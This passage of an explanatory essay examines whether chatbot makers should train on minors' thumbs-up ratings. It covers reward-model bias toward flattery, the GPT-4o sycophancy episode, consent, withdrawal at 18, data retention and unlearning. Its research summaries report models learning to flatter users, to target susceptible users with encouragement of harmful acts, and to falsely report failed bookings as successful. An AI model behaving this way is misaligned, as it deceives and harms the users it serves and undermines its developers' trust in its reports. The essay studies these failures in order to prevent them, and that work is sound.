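| 50% | 45% | −0.20 | 27% |

A three-point drop in the ratings, from 60% to 57%, reduces candour by eight points. Developers need a slightly different formula for thumbs-up ratings because each one applies to a single reply, but a reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can learn the same bias against candour.

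The table assumes that the reward model can't distinguish minors' chats from adults', but mentions of school and a confiscated phone make a 15-year-old's chat easy to identify. The reward model could then learn a gap of 0.41 for chats that look like an adult's and −0.85 for chats that look like a minor's. With the same β, adults would get the candid reply 88% of the time and teenagers about 1% of the time. Keeping minors' share of the ratings low would then protect adults but do very little for minors.

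### What happened when developers trained on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already produced this sort of targeting in a simulation in 2024. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and gave sensible advice to the rest. It recognised the users who rewarded encouragement from background details suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

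The researchers found this hard to prevent. Mixing in safety examples had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but it backfired in a task where the chatbot booked tickets. Instead of learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, as it did without the filter, the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly missed the harmful behaviour.

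No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems. Their results show that training on ratings can teach a model to find and exploit a small susceptible group, but not how often this happens in commercial products. They didn't study age, but teenagers who reveal their age and reward flattery would give a model the same kind of cue.

Five months later, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, a problem the company partly blamed on a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April 2025, changed the model's instructions late on the 27th to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day. Its pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to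 the approval of early users.

Users' approval influenced the GPT-4o update twice, first in training and then in the decision to release it. A rule that only kept minors' ratings out of training would still let their approval influence the release decision. In a statement reproduced in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its own *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also acknowledged that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

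OpenAI still considers ratings useful, and points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. According to *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. The two positions are compatible, since a company can investigate a thumbs-down as a possible fault without training the model to seek approval.

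Later research supports the worry about ratings, but it also shows that people don't always prefer agreement. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of questions. When they chose replies by reward, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

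*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from five families at different stages of training. Base models rarely abandoned an answer because a user objected, while every version with further training sometimes did. That training can include imitating written examples as well as learning from preferences, so the finding doesn't show that ratings in particular are the cause.

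*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a simple link. It examined three sets of human preferences and calculated how often the preferred reply validated the user more than the alternative did, minus how often it validated the user less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from paid workers, and 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on replies. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the preference for validation was often largest where the user was right.

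For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, however, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. These claims are the closest match to a one-sided account of a quarrel. How a company collects ratings may therefore matter a great deal, although the three datasets also differ in their questions and replies. A teenager rating advice about their own quarrel is more like a Chatbot Arena voter than a recruited rater.

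Ratings can also be a poor guide to whether advice about a quarrel helps. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025), 800 people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their past. Those given a flattering chatbot felt 25% more in the right than those given a less flattering one, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher for quality. The researchers measured intentions straight after the chat, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone made up with the other person.

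When people rate a chatbot highly, they may be rewarding the feeling of being understood. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did were especially likely to say their choice understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. The 15-year-old could easily have given a thumbs-up for the same reason.

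### Whether minors rate replies differently

No published study appears to compare the ratings that minors and adults give during their own conversations with a chatbot, so the 30% in the worked example is an assumption. Minors might like flattery more than adults do, or they might recognize it sooner.

The closest measurement is in *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), a study of 284 pairs of US parents and children aged 11 to 15. Each person read two conversations in which a chatbot helped a student whose group had ignored their ideas for a school project. In one, the chatbot was warm and personal, and told the student it cared and would always be there to listen. In the other, it was supportive but reminded the student that AI has no feelings. Among those who expressed a view, 66.8% of the children and 53.4% of the parents preferred the warm chatbot, while 13.8% of the children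 and 28.8% of the parents preferred the other. The rest liked both equally.

If people who liked both are excluded, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the warm style a lead of 1.58 among children and 0.62 among parents. Adding children's ratings to parents' would strengthen the parents' preference rather than reverse it. If children gave a tenth of the ratings, the lead would rise from 0.62 to 0.70.

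These figures don't show how minors would rate flattery. Warmth isn't the same as flattery, and the two chatbots gave similar advice. The participants also read someone else's conversation, which may feel quite different from being told you were right in your own quarrel. The paper is also inconsistent about whether parents chose a chatbot for their child or for themselves. If they chose for their child, some of the difference may reflect parental caution rather than age.

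The study also found that children who preferred the warm chatbot had, on average, worse family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the other one. This result is more worrying for a company that wants to learn from teenagers' approval, because the children most drawn to a chatbot that promises always to be there may be those with the most to lose from relying on it. Training a model to be warmer could also make its advice worse, since *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training increased sycophancy too.

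Larger studies show that preferences between models vary with age, but they leave out minors. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports how 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. The youngest group began at 18, so extending the trend to 15-year-olds would be a guess.

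Companies could fill this gap more easily than outside researchers, because they already hold the ratings and often an age or an age estimate for each account. Without releasing any chats, they could publish what share of adults' and minors' thumbs-ups go to flattering replies and what share go to candid ones. They would need a legal basis for this analysis, since it too would use minors' data, but they could do it before letting those ratings influence a model.

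### What a family can't agree to

Consent normally applies to what is done to the person who gives it. A teenager and a parent can accept the risk that a model will repeat part of their family's story, since most of that risk falls on them. But the teenager's ratings also affect what the model tells a 12-year-old in another country, and the teenager and parent can't consent for that child, even if the consent form is perfect and they understand it completely.

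One reply is that a single rating has almost no effect. In the worked example, adding one vote for flattery to a million adult ratings would reduce the candid reply's lead by 0.0000025. Nobody could detect the change, and it would be absurd to accuse the 15-year-old of harming anyone. People influence strangers all the time without asking permission, such as when they review a restaurant or buy one book instead of another.

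That is a good defence of the teenager, but not of the company. The company chooses whether to collect millions of ratings, how heavily to weigh them and how strongly to train the model towards the result. If those choices produce a chatbot that takes every teenager's side, the company is responsible, however little each rating contributed.

Critics can also rightly object that adults' ratings raise the same problem. An adult can't agree on behalf of strangers either, and OpenAI didn't attribute the GPT-4o episode to minors. Companies should therefore check how ratings of any kind affect a model before they release it. Minors' ratings still need extra care, because minors may be less able to judge whether a pleasing reply is good for them, and a model that learns to recognise teenagers can direct the resulting flattery at them.

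A company couldn't get agreement from everyone its model might affect, and requiring it would rule out almost any change to a chatbot. It is more realistic to make someone accountable for the combined effect of training on the ratings. The family would decide whether the company may use its data, and the company would have to show that training on the ratings doesn't make the model worse for its users. The family's permission shouldn't count as evidence that the model is no worse.

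### Children's interests and their right to be heard

The case for excluding minors' ratings rests on the difference between what a child likes now and what is good for them. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future". On this view, adults hold some of a child's rights in trust and must not close off choices the child should be able to make as an adult. A teenager who learns from daily flattery that the other person is always to blame may find it harder to keep friends or get on with their family later.

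Feinberg was mainly concerned with decisions that shut off large parts of a life, such as denying a child an adequate education. One flattering reply doesn't do that, and teenagers get bad advice from friends all the time. The argument has more force when millions of young people take their problems to the same chatbot, because the company can make flattery the normal response. Even then, it counts against rewarding flattery but doesn't justify ignoring what children want.

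Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child offers a reason to let minors' ratings shape the model. It gives children who can form their own views the right to express them in all matters that affect them, and requires governments to give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity. The convention binds governments rather than companies, and the United States has never ratified it. Still, how a chatbot talks to teenagers affects them, and a company that learns only from adults leaves teenagers out of deciding how it should talk to them.

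This is already a common problem in work on children's safety. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that researchers had built few of the safeguards they proposed and tested even fewer. Saha and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found researchers often define young people's safety through adults and technical measures rather than young people's own experience.

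Standards designed for adults can also fail minors. *YouthSafe* (2025) describes a collection of 12,449 labelled extracts from conversations between young people and AI, covering 78 kinds of risk, including grooming and emotional overreliance. Widely used moderation models performed much worse than a model built for young people, and often missed subtle harms. A chatbot that learns only from adults how to handle quarrels could make similar mistakes.

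But a thumbs-up is a very weak way for a teenager to be heard. The teenager doesn't know that the company is asking how chatbots should treat other people, can't give a reason, and never learns what happened to the rating. Article 12 is about expressing views, and a company can still collect those by asking for them if it excludes teenagers' ratings from training.

### Five ways to treat the thumbs-up

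The simplest standard is a ban on training with minors' ratings. The proposed federal law would impose one in the United States, with exceptions for reducing risk. The 15-year-old's thumbs-up would then have no effect on the reward model. A ban protects other users from any bias that minors' ratings would add, and it protects the teenager from having a rating given in a moment of relief used as training data. It also doesn't depend on whether anyone understood a consent form. Its main drawback is that the company learns less about what minors find confusing or useful.

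A ban would not keep out ratings from minors whom the company mistook for adults. In the earlier example of an age classifier, 0.9% of the accounts left for training belonged to minors. If those minors also gave 0.9% of the ratings, the candid reply's lead would fall only from 0.41 to 0.39. Targeting could still be a problem, since 2% was enough in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, but the minors whom a classifier misses probably write more like adults, which would make them harder for a reward model to single out. The larger weakness is that adults like flattery too, so a company could obey the ban completely and still repeat the GPT-4o episode.

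Under opt-out, the thumbs-up would go into training unless the teenager or a parent had found the right setting, so it protects only the few families who look. The company spends very little and gets the largest collection of ratings, including some from teenagers whose parents would never answer a request. But opt-out treats silence as agreement, and under OpenAI's general rules, opting out doesn't cover chats that the user rates. It also doesn't require anyone to check whether the ratings reward flattery, so it fails both the family and everyone else who uses the model.

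Opt-in by both parent and child protects the family much better than opt-out, because the 15-year-old's rating would count only if both had agreed to that use in advance. However, the group of raters would be smaller and less typical. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* that research requiring parental consent tends to miss the young people at highest risk. If the family does agree, the thumbs-up still rewards the flattering reply as much as it would under opt-out.

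A company could instead recruit a youth panel, under a plan approved by an ethics board. Panel members and their parents would agree to a specific study, and the company would pay the members for their time. They would compare replies to invented quarrels and explain their choices. The company could ask them again a week later, when a reply that felt good at first might look less helpful. The study would not use the 15-year-old's private chat or thumbs-up.

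A representative panel of 400 teenagers would be enough to estimate the share who prefer the flattering reply to within about five percentage points. The company would also know which answers came from minors, so it could examine any disagreement with adults before deciding how to respond. Averaging ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across all users can hide that disagreement.

Having someone other than the person with the problem rate the reply might also reduce flattery. Shapira and colleagues suspect that ratings reward agreement most when people judge answers to their own questions, but they haven't tested this. The benefit may be limited, since Kim and colleagues found that most children preferred the warm chatbot even when reading about someone else's problem.

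Recruiting and supporting a panel takes money and time, and requiring parental permission can exclude some of the same teenagers that opt-in excludes. For a study of teenagers with unsafe homes, an ethics board could approve another safeguard in place of parental permission, but this is hard to arrange for ratings from millions of accounts. A panel can also fail if the company uses it for publicity and ignores what members say, or if it turns their immediate preferences directly into rewards. The ethics board would protect the members, but someone would still need to test how the panel's input affects other users.

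The remaining standard has experts judge what helps minors. Cha and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work with vulnerable young people, including social workers, therapists and psychologists, and showed them invented conversations with two possible replies. In one, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. The teenager might well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that cheerfully suggested gifts, but the experts were alarmed that it ignored the danger. They also criticised chatbots that simply refused to answer, because a child who has finally asked for help may conclude that nobody will give it.

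Their advice would change both replies in the worked example. Participants liked replies that acknowledged a young person's feelings and asked questions before offering solutions. One warned that telling a child to talk to a parent assumes the parent is safe. A candid reply that tells the 15-year-old to apologise could therefore be worse than a sympathetic one if the quarrel involved violence. Experts can explain that distinction in their feedback, which isn't possible with a single thumbs-up.

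Expert judgement protects minors' longer-term interests and doesn't require any of their chats. But it is expensive, and it can impose the experts' own culture or make a chatbot so careful that teenagers stop listening. Experts also disagree. Some participants wanted chatbots to recommend local services, while others worried about asking children where they live. Cha and colleagues treat practitioners' views as one perspective among several.

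To train a model, a company would probably have to turn the experts' views into written instructions for an AI grader, which can reintroduce flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with grading instructions that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It inappropriately agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often than a model trained with instructions that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random had mixed effects, so the result is mainly a reason to test the instructions. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also raises the concern that using AI graders transfers decisions from the people who contribute ratings to the developers who write the instructions.

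A youth panel could check those instructions. The experts might approve a reply that asks the 15-year-old how the parent saw the quarrel, but the panel might say it sounds like a lecture. The company could then change the wording and keep the question. If the two groups disagreed about the substance, the company would have to choose between them and explain why, which it doesn't have to do when it averages a million thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

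## Handling withdrawal, deletion and the eighteenth birthday

If the 15-year-old regrets the chat about the quarrel the next morning, the company can probably still keep it out of every model. If they object at 18, the company can delete its stored copy, but by then it may have trained several models on the chat.

### What research rules require

The Common Rule lets people leave a study without penalty. However, 2010 guidance from HHS's Office for Human Research Protections lets researchers keep and analyse the identifiable data they collected before someone withdrew, provided the analysis is part of the study the review board approved. Researchers may instead agree to destroy the data.

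One reason for this rule is that dropping the data of people who leave a study can distort its results. If side effects drive patients out of a drug trial, for example, the drug will look safer than it is when only the remaining patients are counted. Chatbot training rarely depends on any one person's data in this way, so a company has less reason to keep a chat after its writer withdraws.

Under the EU's GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, although withdrawal doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful. People can also ask a company to erase their data. According to the regulation's preamble, this right is especially important for those who consented as children without fully understanding the risks, even if they are now adults.

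US research guidance also calls for new consent when a child reaches the legal age of consent. HHS considers the parents' earlier permission and the child's assent "not equivalent to legally effective informed consent for the now-adult subject". Researchers should therefore get the person's own consent for any further contact, and also for continued analysis of old data if they can readily identify the person. A review board can waive this requirement on the same grounds as for any adult.

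By that standard, a company that still held the chat under the teenager's account name would have to ask again before using it for research, unless it held only a copy that nobody could readily link to the teenager. The guidance covers the continued use of data, so it probably wouldn't require consent to keep running a model that had finished training.

### What happens to the training setting at 18

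OpenAI notifies the user and any linked parent about a week before it removes the teen protections. The parental link then ends and the user takes control of every setting, but OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* states that "other existing account settings will not change". It doesn't mention the training setting by name. The most natural reading is that this setting stays where the parent left it, and so remains on if the parent never changed it.

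However, some of a parent's choices do lapse. For instance, OpenAI removes a parent's block on ChatGPT's health feature when the accounts are unlinked. If a parent's refusal of training lapsed in the same way when the teenager turned 18, OpenAI could start training on the teenager's chats.

OpenAI does not describe asking the user again about training in either case. Its email to the user may include a button that opens the safety settings, but the training switch is under *Data controls in ChatGPT*. A training setting that a parent chose, or that nobody chose, therefore appears to carry over into adulthood without the user deciding on it.

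Google has a clearer procedure for supervised children who turn 13, or the equivalent age in their country. It asks them to review their account settings and select "I agree" to update the account and keep parental supervision. Its guidance on Gemini gives no similar step at 18. Keep Activity is off by default for teenagers but on for adults, so it matters whether a teenager's setting stays off when they turn 18.

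Microsoft excludes signed-in minors from Copilot training, but the adult default applies once they turn 18. The company stores conversations for 18 months by default, so it could still hold chats that a new adult wrote at 17. Microsoft doesn't specify whether the exclusion depends on the user's age when they wrote the chat or when the company trains on it. It would have to depend on their age when they wrote the chat to keep the promise that a 17-year-old would have relied on.

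### How long companies keep chats

Turning off training and deleting a chat are separate actions, and companies differ on what each one does. OpenAI's and Microsoft's training opt-outs apply to future conversations, and at OpenAI the old ones stay in the user's history. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, turning off the setting also keeps earlier chats out of future training.

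According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company schedules a deleted chat for permanent removal within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. A copy prepared for training could fall under the first exception. A court can also require OpenAI to keep deleted chats, as one did in 2025 during a lawsuit brought by The New York Times. That obligation ended in September.

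The table covers personal accounts. The Amazon entry and Meta's retention period come from their policies as of May 2025, and the rest comes from the companies' more recent help pages.

| Company | How long it keeps chats | What deletion does | Effect on a model already trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them | Removal within 30 days, with exceptions for de-identified copies, security and law | Not stated |
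| Anthropic | In training pipelines, up to 5 years if the user allows training; rated chats, 5 years | Removal from storage within 30 days; no use in future training | None: the data stays in finished models and in runs under way |
| Google | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Removes the user's copy, but reviewed chats stay for up to 3 years | Not stated |
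| Microsoft | 18 months by default | The user can delete one chat or all of them | Not stated |
| Meta | Allowed to keep them indefinitely | The user can delete all chats | Not stated |
| Amazon | Allowed to keep them indefinitely | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic is the most open about what deletion can't do, but it also has one of the longest fixed periods in the table. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced the five-year period and applied it to new or resumed chats. If a service used a similar rule for users who had grown up, an 18-year-old who added a line to the old conversation about the quarrel could bring everything they wrote at 15 under their adult settings. A company should go by the date of each message, not the date of the latest one.

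### Why deletion does not undo training

A company usually trains on a copy of a chat, so deleting the original may not remove the text from the training dataset. Even if the company deleted every copy, a model already trained on the chat would still keep what it had learned from it.

Training adjusts the model's parameters slightly after each batch of text. In symbols, if θ₀ stands for the parameters before the first batch, η for the size of the step and g for the calculated direction of change, two steps look like this:

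θ₁ = θ₀ − η · g(θ₀, batch 1)

θ₂ = θ₁ − η · g(θ₁, batch 2)

If the chat about the quarrel is in batch 1, it affects θ₁. The second change is calculated from θ₁, so it also depends slightly on the chat, as does every later change. The company therefore can't subtract the chat's contribution at the end. No single parameter contains the chat, and the finished model runs without the dataset.

The chat's influence can also spread to other models, because developers often build a new version by training an existing one further, or train one model on another's replies. Leaving the chat out of the next dataset is therefore fully effective only if the next model doesn't build on one that the chat has already influenced.

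Most of what a model learns from one chat is too general to identify anyone, but models also memorise some text word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) estimated that the open model GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of its training text. Larger models memorised more, and passages repeated many times were the most likely to be memorised. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of training text, mainly by asking it to repeat a word forever.

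A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found a more extreme case in 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce short excerpts at least half the time. That book is copied and quoted all over the internet, whereas the teenager's account of the quarrel probably appears once. A model is therefore much less likely to repeat the account word for word, though the risk would grow if the teenager pasted it into several chats.

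### Retraining and unlearning

The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the chat, starting from a point before the chat was used. If it was used in the last stage of training, the company can return to an earlier saved version and repeat only that stage. If it was used in the first stage, the company has to start again. Doing this for each withdrawal would be extremely expensive for a large model. The company could instead collect withdrawals and apply them all whenever it trains a new model from scratch. This costs much less, but families may wait a long time.

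Machine unlearning is meant to avoid the cost of retraining by adjusting the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. A common method trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, while training it on other text to preserve its abilities. The company usually needs the unwanted text to do this, so if it has already deleted the chat as promised, it may have nothing left to use.

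Tests from 2024 found that these methods often hide information instead of removing it. Weijia Shi and colleagues compared eight methods in a benchmark called MUSE. Most reduced the model's ability to repeat the text, but only one avoided leaving strong signs that the text had been in the training data. The methods often damaged the model's general abilities, and they worked poorly when requests came one after another, as they would at a chatbot company.

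Information hidden by unlearning can come back. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, and found that the models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge on average. This rose to 83% after the researchers compressed the models, which is routinely done to make them cheaper to run. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove, and found that the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the others.

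These experiments used open models much smaller than the leading chatbots, and newer methods may work better. A company that wants to offer unlearning should run similar tests on its own model before telling a family that it has removed a chat. For now, unlearning is better suited to stopping a model from repeating a known passage, such as a teenager's address, than to honouring a general request to withdraw.

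### Withdrawing a rating

A thumbs-up affects both the reward model and the chatbot, even though it contains no text for the chatbot to repeat. To remove it properly, the company has to retrain the reward model without the rating, then go back to the version of the chatbot saved before it learned from the old reward model's scores and repeat that stage of training. This is a lot of work, but much less than repeating the first stage of training.

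Removing a whole group's ratings could noticeably change the model, even though removing a single rating would not. In the earlier worked example, minors gave a third of the ratings and the trained model gave the candid reply half the time. If the company dropped all the minors' ratings and repeated both steps, the model would give the candid reply 88% of the time. A company that finds such a bias should therefore correct it for everyone, without waiting for individual families to withdraw.

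Rating a chat also makes it harder to withdraw. Anthropic separates rated chats from the user's ID, which protects the user if the data leaks but may prevent the company from finding a chat the user later asks to withdraw. If the chat was used to train the reward model, that model may also have memorised some of the text.

### Orders to destroy models

US regulators have made a company promise to destroy algorithms built on children's data. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight that recorded their food, activity and weight. The FTC (2022) alleged in its complaint that the companies collected data from children under 13 without proper notice or parental consent, and kept it until a parent asked them to delete it. Hundreds of users signed up as over 13 and later changed their birthdates to show they were younger,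 but kept their access to the app.

The settlement, which a court approved on 3 March 2022, included a $1.5 million penalty. The companies had to delete the data unless a parent later consented, and destroy any algorithms derived from data they had collected illegally. For data they collected from children in future, the deadline for deletion was one year after the child's last use of the app. Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* identifies it as the first children's privacy case to require the destruction of algorithms.

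The order was broad but may have had little practical effect. It covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the children's data, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022). The law firm notes that the FTC never alleged the companies had trained any model on the data, and nobody had identified one to destroy. The case therefore doesn't show how a company would remove children's data from a working product.

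In a 2023 case, the FTC and the Justice Department alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings from Alexa, its voice assistant, indefinitely and failed to honour parents' requests to delete them. The FTC said the recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand children, who speak differently from adults. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, according to EPIC, a US privacy group.

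Amazon agreed to a $25 million penalty and a permanent injunction, according to the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. It had to delete inactive child accounts and certain recordings, and could not use that data to train its algorithms, according to FTC posts quoted in The Western Journal's *Amazon Fined $25 Million for 'Misleading Parents'*. Although Amazon's case has more in common with a chatbot company's, its remedy was weaker in that the measures the FTC announced did not include destroying the models Amazon had already trained.

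Regulators have since turned to chatbots. In September 2025, the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* required companies that offer AI companions to answer questions about their safety and data practices. The order was part of an inquiry, and the FTC did not accuse any company of breaking the law. Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind the companion chatbot Replika €5 million in 2025, partly for lacking effective age checks, and opened a separate investigation into how the company trained its model.

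The US cases concerned data that companies had allegedly collected or kept illegally from children under 13. They don't establish that a company must destroy a model because a 15-year-old who agreed to training later changes their mind. But they give companies a strong reason to record which models they train on children's chats. Without those records, if a regulator found that a company had trained on such chats without valid consent, the company would struggle to argue that it should have to destroy only some of its models.

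### A procedure for withdrawal

The company should record which chats and ratings entered which training run, and which later models it built from the result. Each chat needs a code that a small team can match to the account, so that the company can find any chat it has to withdraw. The team should store the matching list separately from the chats and destroy it once the company has deleted the training dataset. The record would then still show which runs used minors' data, without showing whose data it was.

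Families also need to know the deadline for withdrawing a chat completely. When the company asks for agreement, it could promise to hold each chat for at least 90 days before using it for training, and give the date when it will next finalize a training dataset. A reminder two weeks before that date would give the teenager and parent time to reconsider. The 90-day minimum is a judgement, not a research finding, and a company that trains less often could easily allow more time.

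| When someone withdraws | What the company does with the chat and rating | What happens to models |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut-off date | Deletes its training copies | No model learns from them |
| During a training run | Deletes them from storage and later datasets | The model in training keeps their influence, unless the company restarts the run |
| After the model's release | Deletes them from storage and later datasets | The influence lasts in that model and may pass to models built from it |
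| At 18, with no reply to the new question | Treats silence as refusal and does the same | As above, depending on whether training has started |

Before the eighteenth birthday, the company should send a separate message about training, and not rely on a general notice about new features. It could read:

> **You're about to turn 18, so the choice about training is now yours.** Can we keep using the chats and ratings from before your birthday to train new models? *No / Yes* Can we use your chats and ratings from after your birthday? *No / Yes* If you don't answer, we won't use either. Your parent's earlier answer stops counting on your birthday.

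A company could avoid the question about old chats by deleting its training copies of minors' chats within a year. The 15-year-old's account of the quarrel would then be gone from the company's datasets well before the birthday, though any model already trained on it would remain.

The consent request proposed earlier warns that a finished model may keep what it has learned. The company should put the deadline next to that warning: "If you say no before the date we give you, we can keep your chat out of training. After that, we can only delete our copy and leave it out of later datasets."
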